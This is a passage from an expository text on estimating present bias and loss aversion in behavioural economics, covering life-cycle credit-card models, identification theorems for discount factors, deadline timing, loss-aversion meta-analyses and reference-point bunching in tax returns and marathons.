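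Without present bias, a person would borrow at 11% only if their discount factor δ were below about 0.90. The 30-year investment would then be worth less than 50 cents to them. A single discount factor can therefore explain either the debt or the wealth, but not easily both.

In practice, income fluctuates, families grow and shrink, and withdrawing money from a house or a retirement account is costly. Laibson and colleagues first estimate these features from other data. Then they simulate 10,000 households and find the β, δ and risk aversion that make the simulated households best match real ones on 16 moments. These are the share of households with credit card debt, the average amount of that debt, the wealth of households with debt and the wealth of those without it, each for four age groups.

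The best fit has a β of 0.53 (standard error 0.11), a δ of 0.99 and a risk aversion of 1.9. When Laibson and colleagues fix β at 1, the best-fitting δ is 0.96.

| Moment | Data | β = 0.53, δ = 0.99 | β = 1, δ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with card debt, ages 21–30 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 30.9% |
| Share with card debt, ages 51–60 | 50.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Average card debt, ages 51–60, relative to average income | 10.4% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
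| Wealth of households with debt, ages 51–60, in years of average income | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Wealth of households without debt, ages 51–60, in years of average income | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Simulated households with present bias put money into illiquid assets when their income is high, because they don't expect to need it soon. Later they overspend and borrow on their credit cards. The main model assumes households are naive, but a version with sophisticated households gives similar results. Sophisticated households also want to keep money from their future selves, which gives them another reason to lock it away. Peter Maxted proved that naive and sophisticated households make the same spending choices in a closely related model, so these data provide little information about β̂.

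Both sets of moments are necessary. When Laibson and colleagues left out the debt moments, the estimated β rose to 0.76, and when they left out the wealth moments, it was 0.48. A statistical test rejects even the model with present bias, as expected when three parameters have to match 16 precise figures. But that model's total weighted error is about a tenth of the error without present bias. Letting δ differ between households halved the error of the model without present bias, but it was still well above that of the model with present bias.

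The estimate depends heavily on interest rates. The 11% card rate allows for inflation and for debts left unpaid in bankruptcy. In an influential 2014 model without present bias, Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante instead assumed that people borrow at 6% and earn 6.29% on illiquid wealth. With roughly those rates, Laibson and colleagues estimate β at 1.04 and δ at 0.95. Someone who borrows at 6% to keep an investment that earns more than 6% need not be impatient. Households that overestimate the return on their homes may also wrongly think they are in this position, in which case a model without present bias fits better.

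In most of the other checks, β lies between 0.3 and 0.8. In the 2007 version, the estimated short-run discount rate was 40% a year and the long-run rate was 4.3%, but the short-run rate fell to 15% when risk aversion was also estimated. In the 2023 version, which also estimates risk aversion, the two rates are 64.5% and 1.1%. The gap between the short-run and long-run rates persists across these revisions, but its size varies a great deal.

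The estimate of 0.53 also isn't directly comparable with the β of about 0.9 from experiments on work, because the model treats a whole year as the present. In the Kenyan experiment, most of the present bias disappeared within hours. Laibson and colleagues expect that a model with shorter periods could produce the same debts with a β closer to 1.

Other estimates from field data vary widely. Laibson and colleagues cite a β of 0.36 for welfare recipients and 0.34 for low-income families deciding how much of a tax refund to save. They also cite estimates from job-search data of 0.40 for low earners and 0.89 for high earners. Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman estimated 0.50 from payday borrowing and default, while Allcott and colleagues, who asked payday borrowers for predictions and valuations, estimated 0.74 to 0.83. Part of the variation probably reflects real differences between people, but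 the gap between the two payday studies suggests that the method matters too.

### Why some set of preferences always fits

In the life-cycle model, a household of a given size gets the same utility from a given amount of spending at any age. Researchers who study exercise or medical tests usually know less about how pleasant each option is, so they would like to estimate utility, β and δ together from people's choices over time. In 1994, John Rust showed that choice data generally cannot identify even a single discount factor when utility must be estimated too, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) proved a version of the result for models with present bias in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

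Their theorem assumes that the researcher knows exactly how often people choose each option in every situation and how each choice changes the situations they face later, which is better data than anyone has. It also assumes that people are sophisticated and that the unseen shocks to their utility have a known distribution, as in the logit model. One option, such as doing nothing, has a utility of zero by convention. Under these assumptions, for any β and δ, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces all the choice frequencies. Researchers have since proved similar theorems about the reward functions of AI systems.

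The proof works backward from the last period. Suppose people decide in May whether to exercise, which makes them fit in June, and in June whether to go hiking. Staying at home has a utility of zero in both months, and choice precision is 1.

1. In June there is no later month to consider, so the choices depend only on current utility. If 95% of fit people go hiking, the logit formula gives hiking a utility of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for them. If 63% of unfit people go, its utility for them is 0.53.
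2. These utilities determine how good it is to reach June in each condition. In a logit model, the expected utility of a choice is minus the logarithm of the share who pick the zero-utility option, apart from a constant that cancels. That gives −log(0.05) = 3.0 for fit people and −log(0.37) = 1.0 for unfit people, so being fit is worth 2.
3. In May, 27% of people exercise, and log(0.27/0.73) is about −1. This must equal the current utility of exercise plus βδ × 2. If βδ is 0.9, the utility of exercise is −2.8. If βδ is 0.5, it is −2.

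Two people can both exercise 27% of the time even though one cares much more about June and finds exercise much more unpleasant. If there were also choices in April, the researcher could use the May and June results to calculate the future value of each April option for any β and δ, then pick April utilities that make the model match the observed April choices. The same step works for every earlier month.

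The convention that staying at home is worth zero is also a real assumption, because fit people might enjoy an evening at home more than unfit people do. Abbring and colleagues note that this kind of choice data cannot rule out the assumption, although the assumption can affect predictions about new policies.

### Variables that affect only the future

Researchers usually get around the theorem by adding an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some observed variable affects future payoffs but not the current one. For example, a second town might have better trails. Its June choices imply that being fit is worth 3 there instead of 2, and 38% of its people exercise in May. Log(0.38/0.62) is about −0.5, compared with −1 in the first town. If exercise is equally unpleasant in both towns, the difference of 0.5 must come from the extra unit of future value, so βδ is 0.5 and the utility of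 exercise is −2.

The estimate depends on exercise in May feeling the same in both towns. If people who enjoy exercise tend to move near good trails, some of the extra exercise comes from current enjoyment, and the researcher will overestimate how much people care about the future.

If the problem lasts only two months, May and June, researchers can identify only the product βδ, because people in May weigh June by βδ and have no later month to consider. Abbring and colleagues show that three periods and two exclusion restrictions can identify β and δ separately. In longer problems, several pairs of values may satisfy the restrictions. With ten periods and two restrictions on choices in the first period, there could be as many as 81 pairs, but the researcher can calculate them all and may be able to rule out some as implausible.

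In a 2015 study of whether women get mammograms, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang used exclusion restrictions and offered a general proof that such restrictions identify β, δ and β̂. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord later argued that the main claim had no implications for identification in the model and that its proof was incorrect and incomplete. Their criticism does not show that the parameters cannot be identified. Abbring and colleagues believe their own results support the model in Marc Chan's related study of welfare benefits, and possibly Fang and Wang's model as well. But their method requires people to be sophisticated and does not easily extend to naive people, whose later choices do not reveal what they had expected to choose.

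Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, allowed for both kinds of people. They studied households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria and later choose whether to re-treat them. Under their assumptions, they could identify how common each type of person is and the preferences of time-consistent and sophisticated people. For the preferences of naive and partially naive people, they could identify only a range. They estimated that about two thirds of the sample were time-inconsistent, with considerable present bias among both sophisticated and naive people. By their calculation, the resulting underinvestment in nets cost about four times the price of a net.

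*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) relies on changes over time. If people's tastes stay the same as the final period approaches, any change in how often they choose an option must come from having fewer periods left. Tsubota proves that this variation can identify a single β and a single δ for sophisticated people, provided that some pairs of actions also give the same current utility. In one of Tsubota's examples, women aged 39 to 60 decide each year whether to work. The method would then require a woman to find work exactly as attractive at 58 as she did at 45 if her household income is the same, which is a strong assumption.

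### Why β and δ are hard to separate

Even when β and δ are identified in theory, real data may not contain enough information to tell them apart. Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people over three periods, with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. They recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities, but their estimates from 100 simulated data sets were scattered along the curve β × δ = 0.4. They could therefore estimate the product fairly precisely, but not β and δ separately.

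β and δ are hard to estimate separately because they nearly always appear multiplied together. A person with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5 gives the next period a weight of 0.4, and so does a person with a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.8. They differ in the weight they give the period after that, which is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20 for the first person and 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 for the second, and in how they expect to choose in the meantime. Only a small part of today's behavior depends on those differences. When Abbring and colleagues fitted a model without present bias to the simulated data, they estimated δ at 0.40, so a researcher who ignores present bias can mistake βδ for the long-run discount factor.

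Daljord, Dubé and Kong estimated a discount factor from margarine purchases. Shoppers tend to stay with the brand they bought last, so someone who thinks ahead should avoid becoming attached to an expensive one. The exclusion restriction is that a rival brand's price today helps to predict future prices but doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys the brand they buy. The estimate was 0.41 per week, at which utility four weeks away would be worth less than 3% of utility today. Present bias could lower the estimate, but so could a failure to plan margarine purchases.

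Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for evidence closer to a preference reversal, such as people's willingness to restrict their own future choices. But the gym experiment showed that people may also accept such restrictions by mistake.

### Deadlines

People often file their taxes or pay a fine just before the deadline, and economists have treated this as a sign of present bias. Seung-Keun Martinez, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger studied low-income taxpayers, many of whom filed late in the season although they were owed substantial refunds on average. According to DellaVigna, a model with steady discounting could fit the delays only with a daily discount factor δ of 0.53, which would make a refund a week away worth about 1% of the same amount today. With δ fixed at 0.9999, a model with naive present bias could fit them with a β of 0.92. The preferred estimate of β in the published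 version of the paper is 0.86.

Estimating present bias from when people complete a task requires an assumption about how the nuisance of doing it varies from day to day, because someone with no present bias may also put it off in the hope of an easier day. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) asked what a researcher can learn from completion times without assuming a particular pattern of variation. In their model, the cost or benefit of doing the task is drawn independently from the same distribution each day, and the researcher knows the exact probability of completion on every day.

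For example, suppose that a fine is due within two days, that missing the deadline leads to a penalty of 10, and that δ is 1. People pay on the first day with a probability of 30%. If they haven't, they pay on the second with a probability of 50%. At least two kinds of people would behave like this:

- A time-consistent person for whom paying costs 2 on 30% of days, 8 on 20% and 12 on the other 50%. On the last day, they pay if the cost is 2 or 8, since both are below 10. On the first day, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.2, so they pay only if the cost is 2.
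- A person with a β of 0.5 for whom paying costs 1 on 30% of days, 4 on 20% and 12 on the other 50%. On the last day, the penalty weighs 5, so they pay if the cost is 1 or 4. On the first day, waiting weighs 0.5 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 10) = 3.05, so they pay only if the cost is 1.

The present-biased person would behave the same way whether sophisticated or fully naive. A naive person expects to compare tomorrow's cost with the full penalty of 10, but still expects to pay only if the cost is 1 or 4.

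Heidhues and Strack proved that data on when people complete a task provide no information about β on their own. In their model, the probability that a person completes an unfinished task never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β. For any β, δ and pattern of completion rates that doesn't fall, some distribution of costs reproduces the pattern exactly. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive people. A rush before the deadline is therefore not evidence for or against present bias.

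### How assumed shocks become present bias

In practice, researchers assume a shape for the payoff distribution and estimate β anyway. Heidhues and Strack show how misleading this can be with an example of a time-consistent person who has five days to do a task. The payoff from doing it is uniformly distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher knows this mean and standard deviation, the exact completion rates, and the true δ of 1, but assumes the wrong shape for the distribution.

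| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated β | Squared distance from the true completion rates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the true shape) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Normal (a bell curve) | 0.82 | 0.002 |
| Logistic (a bell curve with heavier tails) | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with long tails) | 0.63 | 0.008 |
| Extreme value (a lopsided bell) | 0.56 | 0.040 |

The table gives the estimates for a naive person, and those for a sophisticated one are almost the same. The third and fourth days show where the error comes from. On the fourth day, waiting means having to do the task on the fifth, when the average payoff is 0, so the person does the task whenever that day's payoff is positive, which happens half the time. On the third day, waiting gives another chance at a good payoff on the fourth. With the true uniform distribution, that chance is worth 0.433, and the payoff exceeds that on 37.5%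 of days.

A researcher who assumes a normal distribution calculates that waiting is worth 0.399 to someone without present bias, and that 34.5% of people should do the task on the third day. The actual rate is higher, as if people undervalued waiting. A β of 0.80 lowers the value of waiting to 0.319 and raises the predicted share to 37.5%. The researcher therefore estimates present bias because the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. Fitting all the days together gives a β of 0.82.

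Choosing the shape that fits best doesn't solve the problem. Among the four wrong shapes, the normal distribution fits best, and it would lead the researcher to conclude that the person is naive and present-biased. In a realistic sample, the researcher could hardly tell from the fit that this shape is wrong, because the average log-likelihood per person is −1.59187 for the normal distribution and −1.59186 for the true one. Even data from 100,000 people would barely favor the true shape. More days don't necessarily help either. In a variant where the person is naive and the true β is 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

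Knowing the right family of cost distributions may not be enough. In another example, a time-consistent person and a sophisticated person with a β of 0.8 each have 30 days to pay a parking fine. Their costs follow log-normal distributions with different parameters, and their completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

### Adding willingness to pay

Heidhues and Strack then suppose that the researcher also knows the value a person places, at the end of each day, on still having the task to do. For taxes, the researcher could ask what the person would pay to have their return filed immediately without doing any of the work themselves. The answer measures this value directly, so the researcher no longer has to calculate it from an assumed distribution.

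In the five-day example, waiting is worth 0.837 at the end of day 1, 0.677 at the end of day 2 and 0.433 at the end of day 3. A person does the task when its payoff exceeds that day's value of waiting. The completion rates are 30.5% on day 2 and 37.5% on day 3, so the payoff lies between 0.433 and 0.677 on about 7% of days.

The value of waiting has two parts. One is β times what the person expects to gain from doing the task tomorrow, and the other is the chance of waiting again times tomorrow's value of waiting. If G₂ is the expected gain on day 2, counting days without completion as zero, then for a sophisticated person with a δ of 1

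0.837 = β × G₂ + 0.695 × 0.677

and G₂ is 0.367/β. The same calculation for day 3 gives a G₃ of 0.406/β. The two gains differ only because the person accepts payoffs between 0.433 and 0.677 on day 3 but not on day 2. The difference of 0.039/β therefore comes from the 7% of days with such payoffs, whose average payoff must be about 0.555/β. Since that average has to lie between 0.433 and 0.677, β must lie between 0.82 and 1.28.

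With five days of data, a researcher can thus rule out strong present bias without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, but cannot tell whether the person has moderate present bias, none at all or a future bias. With 20 days, the range around the true β of 1 is narrow if the researcher already knows δ, but otherwise even a β of 0.84 remains possible.

The method assumes that utility is linear in small amounts of money, but it does not require people to compare payments on different dates, so it avoids the main problem with price lists. Researchers could also ask what people would pay to extend the deadline. In this model, even a sophisticated person with present bias never wants an earlier deadline, because each extra day could be an easy one. If people do ask for earlier deadlines, either their costs follow a different pattern or they have a reason that the model leaves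 out.

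## Loss aversion and the reference point

Loss aversion depends on how an outcome compares with the reference point, the level that a person treats as neutral, whereas present bias depends on when the outcome happens. Outcomes above the reference point are gains and outcomes below it are losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this idea part of prospect theory, their 1979 model of choice under risk.

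To measure loss aversion, a researcher needs to know how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain, and also the reference point below which an outcome counts as a loss. In experiments with gambles, most researchers assume that the reference point is the participant's current situation. Outside the laboratory, the reference point is often harder to establish than the strength of loss aversion.

### What a refused gamble implies

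Researchers usually write the value of a gain or loss x as

v(x) = x^ρ if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^ρ if x is negative

The parameter ρ describes curvature, as α did for convex time budgets, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. A person treats gains and losses alike if λ is 1, is loss-averse if λ is above 1, and is loss-tolerant if λ is below 1.

Suppose a coin toss pays $110 for heads and costs $100 for tails. With linear utility (ρ = 1), the gamble is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × λ × 100, or 55 − 50λ. Refusing is worth zero, so a person who refuses must have a λ above 1.1. To find λ itself rather than this lower limit, the researcher raises the prize until the person is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If that happens at $180, λ is 1.8.

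Before prospect theory, economists explained such refusals by the declining value of additional wealth. But this effect is far too weak to explain why people refuse small gambles. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, only someone with less than $1,100 would refuse.

Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that making utility more curved leads to absurd predictions. Suppose that a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, and let the last $100 they own have a utility of 100. The next $110 can then add at most 100. By the same reasoning, the $110 after that can add at most 90.9, the next at most 82.6, and so on, so even an infinite prize adds no more than 1,100. Each $110 lost lowers utility by at least 10% more than the previous $110, so losing $1,000 lowers it by at least 1,517. This person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000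 or winning any sum at all. Since hardly anyone is that cautious, something other than the declining value of additional wealth must explain why people refuse small gambles.

### Other reasons to refuse

Loss aversion is one candidate, but other features of a person's choices can produce the same refusal.

The value of money may curve differently for gains and losses. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* and found averages that correspond to a ρ of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With these values, refusing the $110 gamble implies a λ above 1.07 if the researcher counts money in hundreds of dollars, above 0.89 in dollars, and above 0.74 in cents. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) warn about this dependence on units in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. It disappears if the researcher assumes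 the same ρ for gains and losses. The lower limit for λ is then 1.1^ρ, so reducing ρ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit only from 1.1 to 1.05.

People may also treat a 50% chance as larger or smaller than it is. Suppose someone weights the chance of winning at 0.40 and the chance of losing at 0.45. With linear utility and no loss aversion (λ = 1), the gamble is worth 0.40 × 110 − 0.45 × 100 = −1, so this person refuses it.

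Finally, some people may dislike gambling whatever the amounts, or refuse gambles out of habit. The $110 gamble gains $5 on average, so someone who would pay $8 to avoid any gamble would refuse it.

### Designs that separate the explanations

If the researcher multiplies both amounts by ten, the average gain rises to $50 and easily outweighs a fixed dislike worth $8. A person with linear utility and a λ of 1.2 still refuses, because the loss grows along with the gain. To separate loss aversion from curvature and probability weighting, researchers also need gambles that involve only gains or only losses. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Han Bleichrodt and two coauthors published a method of this kind in 2016. A simplified version has three steps:

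1. Find the loss at which the person is indifferent between doing nothing and an even chance of winning $110 or losing that amount. Suppose it is $60.
2. Find the certain gain that is as good as an even chance of $110 or nothing. Suppose it is $40.
3. Find the certain loss that is as bad as an even chance of losing $60 or nothing. Suppose it is $28.

In step 1, a 50% chance of winning $110 offsets a 50% chance of losing $60. Steps 2 and 3 convert these chances into sure amounts, so a gain of $40 offsets a loss of $28. This removes the probability weights, and if utility is nearly linear over such small amounts, λ is 40/28, or 1.43. Dividing $110 by $60 would ignore the probability weights and give 1.83.

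When researchers have data on many decisions to accept or refuse a gamble, they can instead fit a logit model in which acceptance depends on the gain, the loss and a constant. Loss aversion, λ, is the coefficient on the loss divided by the coefficient on the gain. Choice precision multiplies both coefficients, so it cancels out of the ratio, and the constant captures any fixed dislike of gambling.

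People might still lean towards refusing a gamble out of habit before they look at the amounts. Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia (2020), in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, used response times to detect this. They offered 49 participants 200 gambles each, with equal chances of winning or losing between $1 and $10. Participants refused 71.5% of the gambles, and on average accepted only when the gain was more than 1.75 times the loss.

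Zhao and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for accepting or refusing a gamble until one side reaches a threshold. In this model, λ affects how strongly the amounts at stake move the evidence towards either threshold. A habit of refusing instead makes the evidence start closer to the refusal threshold, so the person refuses a gamble faster than they would accept the same gamble. Participants took 1.30 seconds to refuse and 1.72 seconds to accept, and refusals were still faster after the researchers adjusted for the amounts.

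The fitted model had a λ of 1.5 and a clear head start for refusal. Leaving out the head start worsened the fit more than setting λ to 1 did. Participants' acceptance rates correlated at 0.88 with their head starts but only at 0.11 with their λs, so the acceptance rate was a poor measure of loss aversion in this experiment. The head start could be sensible if people have learned that the gambles others offer them are usually bad. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the head start by changing the gambles participants saw.

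The way a choice is presented also affects how loss-averse people appear. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list six features of experiments that make people look more loss-averse, including describing the safe option as the status quo. They found that losses no longer weighed more than gains when people chose between a gamble and a certain $0 instead of accepting or refusing the gamble. But *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) argues that differences in probability weighting and curvature, which can make people look loss-averse when they aren't, could also hide loss aversion in such tests.

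### How large λ is

For decades, many economists assumed a λ of 2.25. The figure, from a 1992 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, is the median for 25 graduate students who made choices without real payments. Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, they put the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

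The estimates behind this average vary widely. Their median in the raw data was only 1.69, and a few very high values pull up the mean. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A participant who refuses nearly every gamble can have a very large λ, so reporting the mean instead of the median can roughly double the estimate. The study features that Brown and colleagues recorded, such as the type of participant and the method, explained only 14% of the variation between estimates. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, which might reflect selective publication, although the difference was not statistically significant.

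Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reached a much lower figure in a meta-analysis circulated in 2018 and published in 2024. They obtained the original choices from 17 articles and fitted the same model to all of them, rather than collecting other researchers' estimates. The average λ was 1.31, and only 6 of the 19 data sets showed statistically significant loss aversion. Their approach prevents differences in statistical models from affecting the comparison, but it covers far fewer studies. The gap between 1.31 and 1.955 may therefore come partly from how researchers convert choices into λ and partly from which experiments they include.

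Many experiments also can't detect people who weigh losses less than gains. Someone with a λ of 0.8 and someone with a λ of 1 will both accept every gamble in which the gain is larger than the loss, so only an unfavorable gamble can distinguish them. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, and 60% accepted. With linear utility, that implies a λ below 0.83. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh accepted the same gamble. Economists surveyed by the researchers had predicted the students' choices almost exactly, but expected only 30% of the general population to accept.

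A general taste for gambling does not explain the result, because when no loss was possible, only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90. Inattentive participants choosing at random would accept half of the time, so they alone could not produce a 60% acceptance rate.

Chapman and colleagues then estimated λ and ρ for each person with a computer program that chose each question based on the previous answers. In three representative surveys, between 47% and 57% of people were loss-tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. Loss-tolerant people held more of their assets in stocks, gambled more and had experienced more financial shocks, so the measure seems to reflect real behavior.

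Chapman and colleagues point out that an earlier survey of the general population, which found a median λ of 2.38, used 56 gambles, none of them unfavorable. The same flaw could explain why Brown and colleagues found slightly higher estimates in the general population than among students, the opposite of what Chapman and colleagues observed. A λ of about 2 is a poor guess for any particular person, though it may be a fair summary of past experiments.

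### Loss aversion where nothing can be lost

In all these methods, a refusal counts as evidence of what people want. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) tests whether some refusals come instead from difficulty in working out what a gamble is worth. It uses riskless "mirrors" of lotteries, much like the atemporal mirrors of delayed payments.

In a lottery, a participant imagines 100 boxes of money, one of which the experimenter will open at random. Each lottery has a mirror, in which the participant sees the same boxes but receives their average content for certain. In the loss-aversion task, half of the boxes contain −$10 and half contain a gain, and the participant reports how large the gain must be for them to prefer the boxes to nothing. In the mirror, any gain above $10 guarantees a profit. A participant who insists on a gain of $15 would therefore turn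 down boxes with a gain of $14, even though the mirror would pay a certain $2.

Oprea found that participants often made such mistakes. They also showed the "fourfold pattern" that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting, overvaluing unlikely gains, undervaluing likely ones, and doing the reverse for losses. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes in response to complexity.

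Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argued in a comment on the paper that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25.

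Careless answers can also look like the fourfold pattern. The correct value for 10% of $25 is $2.50, and most of the other possible answers are higher, so random answers will be too high on average. For 90% of $25, most of the other possible answers are lower than the correct value, so random answers will be too low on average.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea argued that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they received feedback. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in every task, including the loss aversion task. About 75% of the deviations were in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and errors in valuing mirrors still correlated with behavior in lotteries.

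The two sides' figures are compatible. Most people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly, and a minority made errors, mostly in one direction. These errors do not establish a common heuristic, because random answers also produce lopsided errors, and a careless person is likely to be careless with both mirrors and lotteries. The evidence is also weaker for loss aversion than for the fourfold pattern. Oprea acknowledges that loss aversion differed between lotteries and mirrors, so the experiment does not show how much of a typical λ reflects mistakes.

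### Where losses begin

Suppose a worker earned $3,000 last month, expected $3,400 this month, had a goal of $3,500, and receives $3,200. That is a gain of $200 relative to past income, a loss of $200 relative to the expectation, and a loss of $300 relative to the goal. Psychologists and economists have used all three as reference points, along with the status quo.

A researcher who can choose the reference point after seeing the data can explain almost any behavior. Suppose a taxi driver earns $30 an hour and finds each hour more tiring than the last, so that after h hours he would pay 4 × h dollars to avoid working another. Without loss aversion, he stops after 7.5 hours, when 4 × h equals 30. Now suppose he has a daily income target and a λ of 2. Below the target, he values an hour's pay as if it were $60, so he would work up to 15 hours to reach it. A target of $300 leads to a ten-hour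 shift, and a target of $390 to a thirteen-hour shift. The researcher can explain any shift between 7.5 and 15 hours by choosing the right target, and a larger λ extends that range.

The theory makes testable predictions only if the researcher fixes the reference point, or a rule for it, using other information. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. In a simple version with linear utility, an outcome x is worth the following to a person who expected r:

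x + η × (x − r) if x is at least r

x + η × λ × (x − r) if x is below r

The parameter η is the weight on gains and losses relative to the weight on the outcome itself. An extra dollar adds 1 + η to utility above the reference point and 1 + ηλ below it, so researchers can infer only the ratio of the two from choices between gains and losses. A ratio of 2 fits an η of 1 with a λ of 3, or an η of 3 with a λ of 2.33. According to DellaVigna, one advantage of behavioral economics is that it has a few widely used models, so researchers can check whether estimates are stable across settings. To do this for loss aversion, they first have to convert the estimates, because a λ of 3 in this model can describe the same behavior as a λ of 2 in the formula for gambles.

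When people are unsure what will happen, they compare each possible outcome with each outcome they expected. Suppose a person with an η of 1 and a λ of 3 is unexpectedly offered the $110 gamble. The reference point is zero, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 × 110 − 0.5 × 4 × 100 = −90, and the person refuses.

If the same person had expected to gamble, refusing would mean giving up a hoped-for $110 as well as escaping a feared loss of $100. Refusing would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 3 × 110 = −115. Gambling brings $5 on average. There is also a 25% chance that the person wins $110 after fearing a loss of $100, and a 25% chance that they lose $100 after hoping to win $110, so gambling is worth 5 + 0.25 × 210 − 0.25 × 3 × 210 = −100. Since this is better than −115, the person gambles. Kőszegi and Rabin require people's expectations to match what they will do. When several plans meet this condition,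 as here, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the one they like best in advance, which is to refuse.

In 2011, Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk, Lorenz Götte and David Huffman tested whether expectations influence the reference point. Participants did a tedious task and had a 50% chance of receiving what they had earned and a 50% chance of receiving a fixed sum instead. Those with a larger fixed sum worked longer, although the fixed sum did not affect the reward for another minute of work. Many stopped when their earnings equaled the fixed sum, as they would if they wanted to avoid ending up with the smaller of two amounts. Later tests of expectation-based reference points have had mixed results. Differences between people may be partly responsible, since a loss-tolerant person should respond in the opposite direction from a loss-averse one.

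### Bunching at zero and at round numbers

Some settings have an obvious candidate for the reference point. Most Americans pay income tax in advance, and when they file a return they either owe a balance or receive a refund. If owing money feels like a loss, people should try harder to reduce their tax when they would otherwise owe a balance than when they are due a refund.

Suppose the discomfort of finding another dollar of savings, say by searching for receipts, rises in proportion to the savings already found. Someone due a refund continues until they have saved k dollars. Someone who owes money values each dollar λ times as much and continues until they have saved λ × k. Someone who owed between k and λ × k before looking for savings stops when the balance reaches zero, because further savings count as gains, which are not worth the discomfort. Balances on tax returns therefore bunch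 at zero.

To measure the bunching, the researcher fits a smooth curve to the number of returns at balances away from zero and uses it to predict the number near zero. If the curve predicts 1,000 returns for each dollar of balance and there are 30,000 more than predicted at zero, the extra people must have come from a range 30 dollars wide. In the model, the width of this range is (λ − 1) × k, which is also the additional amount people save when they would otherwise owe money.

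The bunching identifies only the product (λ − 1)k. This product is $30 whether λ is 2 and k is $30 or λ is 1.1 and k is $300. To estimate λ, the researcher also needs to know how much people save when they are due a refund.

Alex Rees-Jones applied this approach to tax returns from 1979 to 1990 in *Quantifying Loss-Averse Tax Manipulation* (2018). He found bunching at a balance of zero, and also a shift in the distribution of balances among people who still owed money. The shift helps rule out the explanation that people merely dislike the nuisance of making a payment. If that were the reason, people who would owe a little would reduce their balance to zero, leaving a gap just above it, but people who would owe a lot would have no reason to reduce their tax more than anyone else. With loss aversion, everyone who owes money reduces their tax more, so the whole distribution on that side moves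 towards zero.

In *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2017), Eric Allen, Patricia Dechow, Devin Pope and George Wu found bunching in almost 10 million marathon finishing times, with more runners than expected finishing just before round times such as four hours. Suppose a smooth curve predicts 10,000 finishers in every minute around the four-hour mark, but 14,000 finish in the last minute before it, 7,000 in the first minute after it and 9,000 in the next. The 4,000 extra finishers match the 3,000 and 1,000 missing from the two later minutes, so about 4,000 runners sped up, or avoided slowing down, to beat four hours.

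The missing runners help identify the form of the preference. With a constant λ, runners on both sides of the bunch respond smoothly and there is no gap. A gap suggests either that reaching the goal brings a jump in satisfaction or that the first minute of a loss hurts more than the tenth. Estimating λ from the excess would also require knowing how unpleasant it is to run faster, which finishing times alone do not show.

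Allen and colleagues found that runners adjusted their effort near the finish, and that Boston Marathon qualifying times, official pacesetters and the influence of other runners could not account for the bunching of finishing times. This is strong evidence that goals affect effort, but weaker evidence about losses of money, because a runner can tell friends about a time of 3:59 and may care about that for reasons other than loss aversion.

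### Taxi drivers

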